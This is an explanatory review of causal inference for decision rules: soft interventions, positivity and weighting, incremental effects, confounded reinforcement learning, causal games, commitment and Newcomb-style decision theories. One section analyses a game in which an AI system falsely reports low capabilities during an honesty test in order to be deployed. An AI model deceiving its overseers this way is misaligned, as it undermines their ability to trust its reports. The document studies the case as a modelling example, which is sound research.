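Correa and Bareinboim found this mistake in a 1995 paper by Pearl and Robins about plans with two treatments. In the graph Pearl and Robins studied, the effect of a plan that fixes both treatments in advance is identifiable. They concluded that this was also true if the second treatment depended on an observation Z. But that dependence adds an arrow from Z to the second treatment, which makes the first treatment and the outcome dependent given the second. Correa and Bareinboim constructed two models that fit the graph and produce identical records but give different outcomes when the second treatment depends on Z, so the effect of such a plan is not identifiable, as in the example of the test and the two drugs.

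If the records are insufficient to predict a policy's effects, data from an experiment on another variable may make the prediction possible. In one of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, the analyst cannot evaluate a policy for X from observational records alone, but can after adding data from an experiment on Z. The experimenters in this example choose Z at random with probabilities that depend on X, so the probabilities need not be fixed.

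The paper that introduced σ-calculus proved that its rules are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false equation. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, then proved that the rules are complete for soft-transportability, the task of computing a strategy's effect in one setting using causal graphs and data from several. Both the data and the target may involve randomised or conditional strategies. Completeness means that the rules, combined with ordinary probability calculations, can derive any effect that is computable from the graphs and these data. If no derivation exists, the analyst needs more data or assumptions that the graphs do not express, such as linear effects.

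Results like these also depend on what the records contain. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva et al., 2022) examines an earlier algorithm for combining data from several experiments and shows that the rules of do-calculus are sound only if the observational distribution satisfies a positivity assumption. The earlier proof of completeness fails under this assumption, so the paper gives a new algorithm that is sound and complete.

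### Options the old rule never used

Suppose the clinic's old rule was to treat only severe patients. The records then contain no treated mild patients and no untreated severe ones. If a and b are the recovery rates of these two missing groups, the recovery rate under a fair coin is

0.36 + 0.3a + 0.2b

Without other information, it could be anywhere from 36 to 86 percent, however many records the clinic has.

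The usual positivity assumption, also called overlap, requires the old rule to give every option some chance in every context. Evaluating one particular strategy requires a weaker condition. Schmidt and Wikle (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects*, use "weak positivity", which only requires the new rule to avoid any option that the old rule never chose in the same context. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) also defines overlap relative to the new strategy, but requires the ratio of old to new probabilities to stay above some positive minimum, which limits how large the weights can get.

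Large weights are a problem because a few patients then determine the answer. A common measure is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For predicting the results of a fair coin in the clinic, it depends on the old rule as follows:

| Old rule (mild / severe patients treated) | Largest weight | Effective share of the records |
|---|---|---|
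| 50% / 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 25% / 75% | 2 | 75% |
| 10% / 90% | 5 | 36% |
| 1% / 99% | 50 | 4% |
| 0% / 100% | Undefined | No estimate possible |

Medical records often have this problem because doctors follow guidelines. *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use* (2026) discusses trials in which some patients start an additional glucose-lowering drug when a blood test passes a threshold. To learn what would happen to these patients without the drug, analysts need data on patients whose doctors departed from the guidelines. These patients are rare, so they get extremely large weights, and the estimate depends heavily on a few people.

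With several decisions, each record's weight is the product of its weights at the individual decisions. If the clinic made ten decisions per patient under the 25/75 rule, using its records to predict the effect of ten coin tosses would reduce the effective sample to about 6 percent of the records (0.75¹⁰). The largest possible weight would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### Strategies that tilt the old probabilities

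Analysts can limit the weights by asking about strategies that stay close to the old one. The most common choice multiplies the odds of treatment by a constant δ. If the old rule treats a patient with probability p, the weights are

δ / (δp + 1 − p) if the patient received the treatment, and 1 / (δp + 1 − p) if not.

For δ = 2, the weights always lie between 1/2 and 2, even if the old rule treated only one such patient in a million. Doubling the odds of treatment under the 25/75 rule means treating 40 percent of mild patients and 85.7 percent of severe ones. The weights then range from 0.57 to 1.6, and the predicted recovery rate is 72.1 percent.

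If the old rule always or never treats a certain kind of patient, doubling the odds leaves those patients' treatment unchanged. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) explains that these strategies therefore do not require positivity. However, they answer a more modest question. If the clinic has treated all severe patients and no mild ones, doubling the odds changes nothing, so the predicted recovery rate is the old 72 percent. That prediction is correct, but it does not help a manager who wants to start treating mild cases.

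Some tilts need stronger assumptions. Schmidt and Wikle propose raising the odds of treatment to a power δ. Powers above 1 concentrate treatment on patients who were already likely to get it, and powers below 1 move everyone's probability towards one half. With a power of 1/2, a patient's chance of treatment rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, so the weight is about 99. Their conditions on the strategy hold automatically for powers of 2 or more. For smaller powers, they assume that the old probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

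Even with moderate weights, the analyst still has to estimate the old probabilities and the outcomes. Schmidt and Wikle tested a correction that adds the weighted errors of the outcome model, as in the clinic example, and a term for errors in the estimated probabilities. They simulated records with four confounders and multiplied the odds of treatment by factors from about 0.1 to 10. In the harder version, they gave the models only distorted forms of the confounders. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value, which should be about 95 percent of the time. SoftBART is a Bayesian model that sums many smoothed decision trees, and the non-Bayesian method combines several machine-learning models.

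| Number of records | Non-Bayesian, uncorrected | Non-Bayesian, corrected | SoftBART, uncorrected | SoftBART, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70.3% | 94.6% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.3% | 93.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |
| 5,000 | 40.4% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |

The uncorrected non-Bayesian method did worse with more data, because its intervals shrank to a third of their length around estimates whose bias hardly changed.

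Schmidt and Wikle also applied the correction to a US health survey from 2017 and 2018, using 2,340 people with complete records. Young, healthy people almost never receive statins, so the data can't show what would happen if everyone took them. Going from much lower to much higher odds of treatment reduced predicted LDL cholesterol by about 13 mg/dL, whereas statins commonly lower it by about 39 mg/dL in clinical trials. Schmidt and Wikle attribute the difference to a more realistic change in prescribing and a lower-risk population. Hidden confounding may also contribute, because doctors tend to prescribe statins to people whose cholesterol is high, and the covariates they list do not include cholesterol before treatment. This would make the drug look less effective than it is.

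Two other papers extend tilting to more complicated decisions. *Efficient Inference for Incremental Causal Effects of Time to Treatment* (2026) covers decisions about when to start a treatment, and provides confidence bands that hold for a range of tilts at once. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) covers several treatments given together. The analyst specifies how the odds of each treatment should change, and the method finds the joint distribution that meets these constraints while staying as close as possible to existing practice. Such a distribution does not always exist, and the paper characterises when it does.

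### Policies as interventions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the rule that generated the records is called the behaviour policy. Bareinboim and colleagues treat replacing it with a new policy π as an intervention, written do(π). They then classify learning tasks partly by how the agent gets its data and what it assumes about the environment:

| Task | Source of data | Assumption |
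|---|---|---|
| Off-policy learning | Watching another agent | No unrecorded variable affects both actions and rewards |
| Online learning | Acting in the environment | None needed about confounding |
| Causal identification | Watching another agent | A causal graph, which may include hidden causes |

Their example of an inventory manager shows what can happen when the off-policy assumption fails. Each day the manager sees whether the stock is full and decides whether to buy more. Unrecorded operating errors affect both this decision and the day's profit. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 a day for every combination of stock level and decision, so the decision seems not to matter. But if a program made the decision from the stock level alone, the errors would no longer influence it. The best such policy would earn 0.82 a day, and the opposite policy would earn 0.18.

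The records aren't enough to identify this opportunity. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second environment that produces the same pattern of stock levels, decisions and profits, but where buying has no effect on profit and every policy earns 0.1 a day. They prove that such an environment exists for any environment with this kind of graph, which allows for hidden causes.

Reinforcement learning usually models such problems as Markov decision processes, where the future depends on the past only through the current state and action. Checking the data for this property would not reveal the hidden errors, because the property holds both in the manager's records and under the new policies.

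### Signs that a prediction may fail

An analyst should check the weights before looking at the predicted outcome. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) measures overlap in its simulations by the share of people with treatment probabilities near 0 or 1, the smallest probability, and the largest weight. Analysts often cap extreme probabilities to stabilise an estimate, but the simulations allow probabilities as low as 0.001 because heavier capping would have hidden the instability.

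The average weight should be close to 1. If the old rule treated only severe patients, every record would have a weight of 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 for predicting the coin's results. The average would then be 0.5, because half of what would happen under the coin is missing from the records. An average far from 1 can also mean that the old probabilities are wrong.

Missing contexts are harder to notice, because people who never appear in the records have no weights. If the clinic starts admitting children, reweighting the adults' records won't predict the children's recovery. A strategy can also create new contexts. For example, giving everyone a strong first drug may cause side effects that no doctor has had to treat before. The analyst should list the situations where the new rule will apply and count the records for each.

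Hidden causes of past choices may not show up in the weights or anywhere else in the records. In the clinic without severity data, the weights for the coin look harmless, at 1.11 and 0.91, but the prediction is still wrong. The analyst can ask the people who made the decisions what they took into account, or calculate how wrong the prediction could be. With no assumptions about hidden causes, the clinic's records imply only that between 35 and 85 percent of patients would recover under the coin. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* develops methods that allow for hidden confounding when estimating the effects of tilted strategies.

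A small experiment would test the prediction more directly. The clinic could toss the coin for some patients and compare their recovery rates with the predicted ones, separately for treated and untreated patients. The overall recovery rate would differ from the prediction by only 2.5 percentage points, and the clinic would need about 1,400 patients for this gap to be twice its standard error. Among treated patients, the recovery rate would be 78 percent instead of the predicted 70, and this gap would be twice its standard error with about 110 treated patients.

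## Deciding whether other agents can respond

The predictions so far assume that one agent's decision rule changes and everything else stays the same. Storms and illnesses meet this assumption because they don't react to anybody's strategy, but people may. If patients learn that the clinic treats only severe cases, some of them will exaggerate their symptoms, and the doctor's observations will no longer mean what they did under the old rule.

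Changing the action and changing the decision rule led to the same calculation when there was only one doctor. With several agents, the two changes can give different answers, because the other agents may respond to a new rule if they know about it.

### A job market with two decision-makers

In a multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch introduced in the early 2000s, each decision node and each utility node belongs to an agent. A policy profile, which assigns one policy to each agent, turns the diagram into a Bayesian network. Hammond and colleagues call the diagram a causal game if this network is causal under every policy profile. A causal game is the multi-agent version of a causal influence diagram.

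Their main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working with probability 1/2 and otherwise lazy. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees this decision but not the worker's temperament, and then hires or rejects them. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

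With T for temperament, W for the worker's choice and F for the firm's, the joint distribution is

P(t, w, f) = P(t) × π₁(w | t) × π₂(f | w)

where π₁ is the worker's rule and π₂ is the firm's.

If the firm thinks that an applicant is hard-working with probability x, hiring is worth 3x − 2(1 − x) = 5x − 2 and rejecting is worth −x. The firm therefore prefers to hire if x is above 1/3. Let q be the probability that it hires a graduate and r the probability that it hires a non-graduate. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

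| Worker's rule | q (graduates) | r (non-graduates) | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go to university | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| Always go | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

In the first, half the non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires them all and university would only be a cost. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything.

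In the second, every graduate is hard-working, and so are one third of non-graduates. This makes the firm indifferent about hiring non-graduates, and it hires four fifths of them. A hard-working worker then gets 4 whether or not they go to university, while a lazy one gets 4 by not going and only 3 by going.

In the third, everyone goes because the firm hires too few non-graduates. A lazy worker gets 3 by going and 5r by staying away, so r can't be more than 3/5.

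The firm's expected utility is 1/2 in every case, so it gains nothing on average from seeing who went to university.

### Mechanism variables

The diagram has an arrow from the worker's choice to the firm's because the firm sees that choice, but it cannot show that the firm's best decision rule depends on the worker's rule. Hammond and colleagues therefore give every node an extra parent, called its mechanism variable. The value of this variable is the node's whole table for a chance or utility node, and the decision rule for a decision node. They call the enlarged graph a mechanised graph.

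An arrow between mechanism variables always ends at a decision rule, and it means that the agent takes the mechanism at the arrow's tail into account when choosing that rule. The firm needs to know the worker's rule to work out how many graduates are hard-working, and the worker needs to know the firm's rule to work out what a degree is worth. The arrows between the two rules therefore form a loop, although the original graph has none.

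An arrow is necessary only if changing the mechanism at its tail could change which rules are best for the agent. The modeller can test this by d-separation, leaving out the arrows between mechanisms. For agents who choose best responses, an arrow is needed in either of two cases:

- The mechanism is connected to the agent's later utilities, given the agent's decision and observations.
- The mechanism is connected to the observations themselves.

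The path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility is π₁ → W ← T → utility. The firm observes W, which is a collider, so the path is open and the arrow is needed. The worker doesn't need to know the firm's payoffs if it knows the firm's rule.

Finally, each decision rule has a rationality relation, which lists the rules that the agent might choose given the values of the other mechanisms. It may list more than one because agents can be indifferent, as the firm is when exactly one third of applicants are hard-working. The usual relation is best response, but the modeller can choose another, such as one that accepts any rule whose expected utility is close to the best. A policy profile that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome. If all agents choose best responses and each has one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

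Causal models normally assume that mechanisms are independent, so that replacing one does not change the others. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games.

### Changing an action or changing a rule

A post-policy intervention changes a variable after all the agents have fixed their policies, so the analyst solves the original game first and then replaces the variable's factor. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable before the agents choose their policies, so the analyst changes the game first and then solves it. The two interventions differ in what the agents know when they choose their policies. In both cases, the firm acts after the worker.

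Suppose someone sends every worker to university without the firm's knowledge. This is a post-policy do(W = university). The firm keeps its old rule and hires graduates with probability q, and university costs 3/2 on average, so the worker's expected utility is

5q − 3/2

In the second and third equilibria, q = 1 and the worker gets 7/2. In the first, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the worker gets anything from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues write the answer as {−3/2, 7/2}, which means only those two values. Their own list of equilibria includes every q from 0 to 1, so the correct answer is the interval [−3/2, 7/2].

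Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament, and the firm knows this before choosing its rule. Half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are then hard-working, so the firm hires everyone. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4.

These two examples differ in what happens to workers as well as in what the firm knows. The table separates the two:

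| Worker's expected utility | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50:50 lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

For the hidden lottery, the worker gets (5q + 5r)/2 − 3/4, which is between 1.75 and 4.25 in the first equilibrium, 3.75 in the second and between 1.75 and 3.25 in the third.

The hidden lottery is an ordinary stochastic intervention that replaces π₁ and keeps π₂. The announced lottery also replaces π₁, but the firm then chooses a new π₂. The resulting distribution is still that of a stochastic intervention, but on two variables, and the analyst has to solve a game to find the new π₂.

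Observing a rule differs from imposing it. Learning only that a worker went to university rules out the first equilibrium and leaves that worker's expected utility at 4 or 7/2. If the analyst learns that the worker's rule is a 50:50 lottery, no equilibrium fits, so the model gives no expected utility. If the analyst imposes that lottery instead, the worker's expected utility is 17/4.

An intervention can start in one column of the table and later move to the other. In Hammond and colleagues' example, the firm uses an automated hiring system. If engineers trained the system before the lottery began, its hiring rule would stay fixed for the first applicants, but it would respond once they retrained it on lottery graduates.

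When drawing the graph, the modeller decides whether other agents can respond. Modelling another agent's choice as a chance node with a fixed probability table assumes that the agent can't adapt. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives a deterrence example in which an adversary may launch an aggressive operation. The example represents this choice as the adversary's own decision node so that the adversary can respond.

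### Several equilibria, several answers

A question about a causal game often has several answers, because the game can have several equilibria and the model doesn't assign them probabilities. An analyst can report what is true in every equilibrium, for example that secretly sending everyone to university never gives the worker more than 7/2. The analyst can also report the highest and lowest values, or assume a probability for each equilibrium.

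A stricter definition of equilibrium sometimes narrows the range. Trembling-hand perfection, for example, requires each rule to be a limit of rules that are best when agents make small mistakes. In the job market, this requirement leaves the range for q unchanged. If lazy workers go to university by mistake more than twice as often as hard-working ones, fewer than a third of graduates are hard-working, so the firm does best to reject them.

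Records can show which of the worker's three rules is in use. But if nobody goes to university, the firm's records contain no graduates, so they can't reveal q. The clinic had the same problem with treatments that its old rule never used.

A reported equilibrium is worth checking, by changing one agent's rule at a time, before anyone relies on it. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging renewing customers more than new ones. They treat the ban as a pre-policy intervention because insurers would know about it before setting prices. In the model, an insurance policy costs each of two firms £206 to provide, and 60 percent of customers start with the first firm. Switching costs 72 percent of customers £38, and the rest never switch. According to the paper, the first firm would charge £288 after the ban and the second £250.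 Renewing customers, who paid £244 before, would be worse off.

These prices are not an equilibrium. The first firm's customers would save exactly £38 by switching, so those who can switch are indifferent. If they stay, the second firm earns £1,760 per 100 customers in the market, but could earn about £3,580 by charging £249 and attracting them. If they leave, the first firm earns about £1,380, but could earn £4,860 by charging £287 and keeping them. If only some leave, at least one firm still gains by cutting its price. The reported price rise is therefore not evidence of how insurers would respond to a ban.

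### When there is only one agent

If only one agent makes decisions, nobody else's rule can change. Replacing the factor for a decision then gives the same product whether the analyst intervenes on the decision node or on its mechanism variable. Hammond and colleagues describe the two interventions as essentially equivalent for an agent with sufficient recall, whose decision rules don't depend on each other in a loop. If the agent's later rules are already optimal after every possible earlier choice, the agent has no reason to revise them when the first decision changes.

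Hammond and colleagues don't prove the equivalence, however, and it doesn't extend to every intervention. An agent who knows in advance about a change to a later decision may revise an earlier one. Suppose the government orders the electricity company to build the conventional reactor. If the order comes as a surprise after the company has tested the advanced design, the company's expected profit is $6.76 billion, which is $7.76 billion minus the $1 billion cost of the test. If the company knows about the order beforehand, it skips the test and its expected profit is $7.76 billion.

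An agent can also respond to a change in a chance variable. If someone jams the barometer so that it always reads low, a sailor who still trusts it never leaves port and gets 0. A sailor who knows about the jam ignores the barometer, always sails and averages 10. So even with one agent, the analyst has to ask whether that agent will know about the change.

### Interventions that only some agents see

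All agents can see pre-policy interventions, and none can see post-policy ones. Real changes are often visible to some agents but not others. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets each agent see any subset of the interventions.

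They build all interventions from four primitive operations:

| Operation | What it changes | Example in the job market |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a variable | Its conditional distribution, and possibly its parents | Send every worker to university |
| Fix a mechanism variable | A node's table, or how an agent chooses its rule | Commit the worker to a 50:50 lottery |
| Add a variable | The graph gains a node, with its table and arrows | Introduce an aptitude test |
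| Remove a variable | The graph loses a node and its arrows | Abolish the test |

Mishra and colleagues prove that the four operations are sound and complete. Soundness means that each operation is a valid intervention, because it turns the distributions for one game's rational outcomes into those for another's. Completeness means that every intervention is some combination of the four. To prove completeness, they add all the variables of the new game, remove all those of the old one, and then attach the new rationality relations. This works for any two games, so a description in terms of the four operations always exists, but it may be long, and the intervention may be impossible to carry out.

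A second theorem shows that the analyst can always arrange the primitive operations in stages so that each agent sees the game as it stands at one of the stages. If two agents see different changes, the analyst applies the first agent's changes, then undoes them and applies the second agent's. At each stage, the analyst solves the current game and fixes the decision rules of the agents who see no further changes. The order of operations matters, because setting a variable to *a* and then to *b* leaves it at *b*.

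The published algorithm picks one rational outcome at random at each stage, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers. The game of two forgotten choices has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, contrary to Mishra and colleagues' claim that one always exists.

One example in the paper moves the job market to a town where everyone is hard-working. In the second equilibrium of the original game, the firm hires 17/20 of applicants. (The paper gives 9/10, which is the rate for hard-working applicants alone.) If everyone became hard-working but neither the firm nor the applicants adjusted their decision rules, the rate would rise to 9/10. If both knew about the change, the firm would hire everyone.

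Changing what an agent observes can also change which rules depend on each other. If the firm can no longer see who went to university, its best rule no longer depends on the worker's rule. If both sides know this, no worker goes to university, and the firm hires everyone because half of all applicants are hard-working. The worker gets 5, at least as much as in any equilibrium of the original game, and the firm still gets 1/2.

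Telling only one agent about a change can have perverse effects. Mishra and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these prison terms in years:

| Alice's term, Bob's term | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |

Both defect, and they serve four years in total. Now suppose that mutual cooperation would set both free, but only Alice knows this. In the game she sees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If she picks between them at random while Bob defects, the reward for cooperating raises the expected total to (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 years.

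Alice will cooperate only if she is certain that Bob will. If she knew that Bob had not been told about the reward, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. The calculation therefore assumes both that Bob doesn't know about the reward and that Alice wrongly believes he does. An analyst using this method should check that each agent believes the others see the same game.

### Commitment

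Commitment is a pre-policy intervention on one's own decision rule. A leader fixes a rule in advance and reveals it, and a follower then chooses a best response. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which neither player sees the other's move:

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

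Without commitment, the leader plays T, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower responds with L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3.

A random commitment is better still. If the leader plays T with probability p, the follower gets p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so is willing to play R if p is at most 2/3. The leader then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. The best commitment is p = 2/3, which gives the leader about 3.67 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The leader can avoid relying on the tie-break by choosing p slightly below 2/3.

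| Leader's rule | Leader's payoff if the follower doesn't know | Leader's payoff if the follower knows |
|---|---|---|
| Always T | 2 | 2 |
| Always B | 1 | 3 |
| T half the time | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| T two thirds of the time | 1.67 | 3.67 |

(Mishra and colleagues give 2 for a secret commitment to B, but by their payoff table it is 1.)

A leader who can commit to a rule therefore has another reason to randomise, because the follower responds to that rule. The leader benefits from this only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the result. A follower who saw the move would answer T with L and B with R, so the leader would get 2 from T and 3 from B, and could do no better than always playing B.

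The model also assumes that the commitment is binding. Once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play T for certain and get 4. In the mechanised graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the leader's rule, so the leader can't reconsider. The modeller needs a real reason to assume the leader is bound, such as a contract or a machine that carries out the rule.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies pre-policy interventions to groups of learning agents, changing one chosen agent's strategy to guide the whole group towards a preferred outcome. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) instead build a game from a structural causal model. Each step of play in this game is an intervention on the agents' variables.

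### What agents know about each other

The answers for announced interventions depend on two assumptions: all the agents know the tables in the game, and the modeller knows how the agents choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues call the first a common prior assumption.

Both assumptions affect the announced lottery. If the firm wrongly thinks that only 30 percent of workers are hard-working, which is below its threshold of one third, it rejects everyone, and the worker's expected utility is −0.75 instead of 4.25. If the firm has the right figure but is willing to use any rule whose expected utility is within 0.1 of the best, it may reject up to a tenth of applicants, because each rejection lowers its utility by 1 on average. The worker's expected utility is then between 3.75 and 4.25.

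The modeller could handle the firm's mistake by replacing the true share with the firm's estimate when working out the firm's rule. This is harder when agents are also wrong about each other's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give the example of a person deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low. Its payoff is 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not.

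The person already knows the system's true capabilities and is testing its honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the person, deploying a dishonest one −5, and not deploying 0. The system mistakenly believes that the person sees only its report and wants to avoid deploying highly capable systems. It also believes that this is common knowledge.

In the real game, there is an equilibrium where the system reports truthfully and the person deploys it if it does. In the game the system imagines, there is an equilibrium where the system always reports low capabilities and the person deploys it after any such report. If each follows the equilibrium of the game they believe in, the system always reports low capabilities, and the person rejects it in the 10 percent of cases where this is false. The system expects a utility of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This behaviour is not an equilibrium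 of either game, so an analyst who solved only one of them would not predict it.

Foxabbott and colleagues represent each agent's beliefs as a separate influence diagram, with further diagrams for what it thinks the others believe. They prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists if the model is finite and all agents have perfect recall, but argue that it is a poor prediction of behaviour. If a person is certain that the game a system believes it is playing is not the real one, any behaviour in that game counts as a best response for the person, even a random choice. In equilibrium, the system can therefore expect random behaviour from someone it believes to be rational.

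Their alternative limits how many levels of belief the agents consider, and works outwards from the innermost one:

1. The system thinks the person expects truthful reports, and so would deploy after a report of low capabilities.
2. The system therefore always reports low capabilities.
3. The person predicts this, checks the report against the true capabilities, and deploys only if it is honest.

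At each step, the analyst fills the other agent's decision node with a fixed rule and solves a decision problem for one agent. The starting rule in step 1 is an assumption that can affect the result. If the system instead thought that the person expected every report to be "low", it would predict that deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the person, and its choice would not change. But if 20 percent of systems were highly capable, deploying would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, and the system would no longer expect a report of low capabilities to get it deployed.

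*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008, online since 2014) had already allowed for such disagreements. It includes a node for the model of the world an agent uses to decide, and lets agents hold conflicting beliefs about which model that is. In either framework, the modeller has to find out what each agent believes about the others, which the agents' past choices may not reveal.

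## When the choice is itself evidence

In the clinic's records, treatment was evidence of severe illness, because the doctor mostly treated severe cases. But a manager who ordered treatment for everyone would not make anyone sicker. The calculations so far have assumed that the decision maker, like the manager, sets the decision from outside. That assumption is harder to defend if somebody has already predicted the decision and acted on the prediction.

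### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box if they expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

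MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw this problem as a graph with mechanism variables, the added parents that hold each node's table or decision rule. The agent's rule has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction. The act and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff, but there is no arrow between them. Three theories of rational choice then differ in what the agent does to the graph when working out expected payoffs:

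| Theory | Operation | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | Intervene on the act | $1,000,000b | $1,000,000b + $1,000 |
| Functional | Intervene on the decision rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Conditioning on the act leaves the path act ← rule → prediction open, so the act is evidence about the contents of the box. The expected payoff is therefore 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 for two-boxing.

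Intervening on the act deletes the arrow from the rule to the act, so the chance b that the box is full is the same for both acts. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever b is.

Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction, which gives the first pair of figures again. The predictor here is like the firm that hears about a lottery before choosing its hiring rule. Intervening on the rule is therefore a pre-policy intervention, while intervening on the act is post-policy.

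### The case for each theory

The usual argument for conditioning on the act is that it pays. Nearly all one-boxers leave as millionaires and nearly all two-boxers don't.

Conditioning does badly in the smoking lesion problem, though. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them a fatal cancer, which only 1 percent of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1 million. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90 percent of them smoke, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Conditioning on the act gives expected values of $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for refraining, even though refraining can't remove a lesion. Intervening on the act gives $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining, so the agent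 should smoke.

Some evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defence". A person with the lesion already feels the urge to smoke, and once they take that urge into account, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion. The same defence leads to two-boxing if the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can feel. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that the defence doesn't cover every case, since a predictor might also forecast whether the agent will follow the inclination.

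The best argument for causal decision theory is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. Causal theorists answer the objection that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could design a problem to reward any rule, even one that always picks the first option alphabetically. They reply that Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act it expects, however the agent arrives at that act.

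The causal theorist's attitude to commitment is a more serious difficulty. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 for a binding contract to one-box, because signing it would affect the prediction. Afterwards, they would want to break it. They would never want a contract not to smoke, because signing one would have no effect on the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory explains this difference. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure produced a different output. A competent predictor has modelled that procedure, so the graph has an arrow from the procedure to the prediction. The lesion causes cancer whatever the procedure outputs, and the graph has an arrow from the lesion to the procedure. Intervening on the procedure therefore changes the prediction but not the lesion, so a functional agent one-boxes and smokes.

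The price of this policy is clearer when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills the second box if they expect the agent to one-box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million can take it with or without the extra $1,000, and both evidential and causal theorists take everything. But the rule "take one box if the second is full, otherwise both" earns 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 on average, against $11,000 for always taking both. A functional agent gets this result only if it chooses the rule without conditioning on what it has seen, a property called updatelessness, and it then gives up a visible $1,000 whenever the second box is full.

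In the transparent version, MacDermott and colleagues make the prediction depend on the agent's rule. If the predictor forecast the act instead, an agent could make every prediction wrong by following the rule "one-box only if the second box is empty", and the graph would contain a loop from the prediction to the act and back.

### Physical and logical causation

So far, ordinary causation is enough to justify intervening on the rule, because the predictor examined it. Functional decision theory goes further in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two agents with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

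If an intervention on the agent's rule alters only one physical copy of it, the twin is unaffected, so defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the chance that the twin cooperates. A functional agent instead imagines the shared code producing a different result wherever it runs. Both copies then act alike, so cooperating is worth $1 million and defecting is worth $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation.

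Their classification has six theories. Under the "updateless" ones, the agent evaluates whole rules and ignores what it has observed:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent version | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential: condition on the act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal: intervene on the act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional: intervene on the act, logically | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
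| Updateless evidential: condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal: intervene on the rule, physically | One box | One box | Defect |
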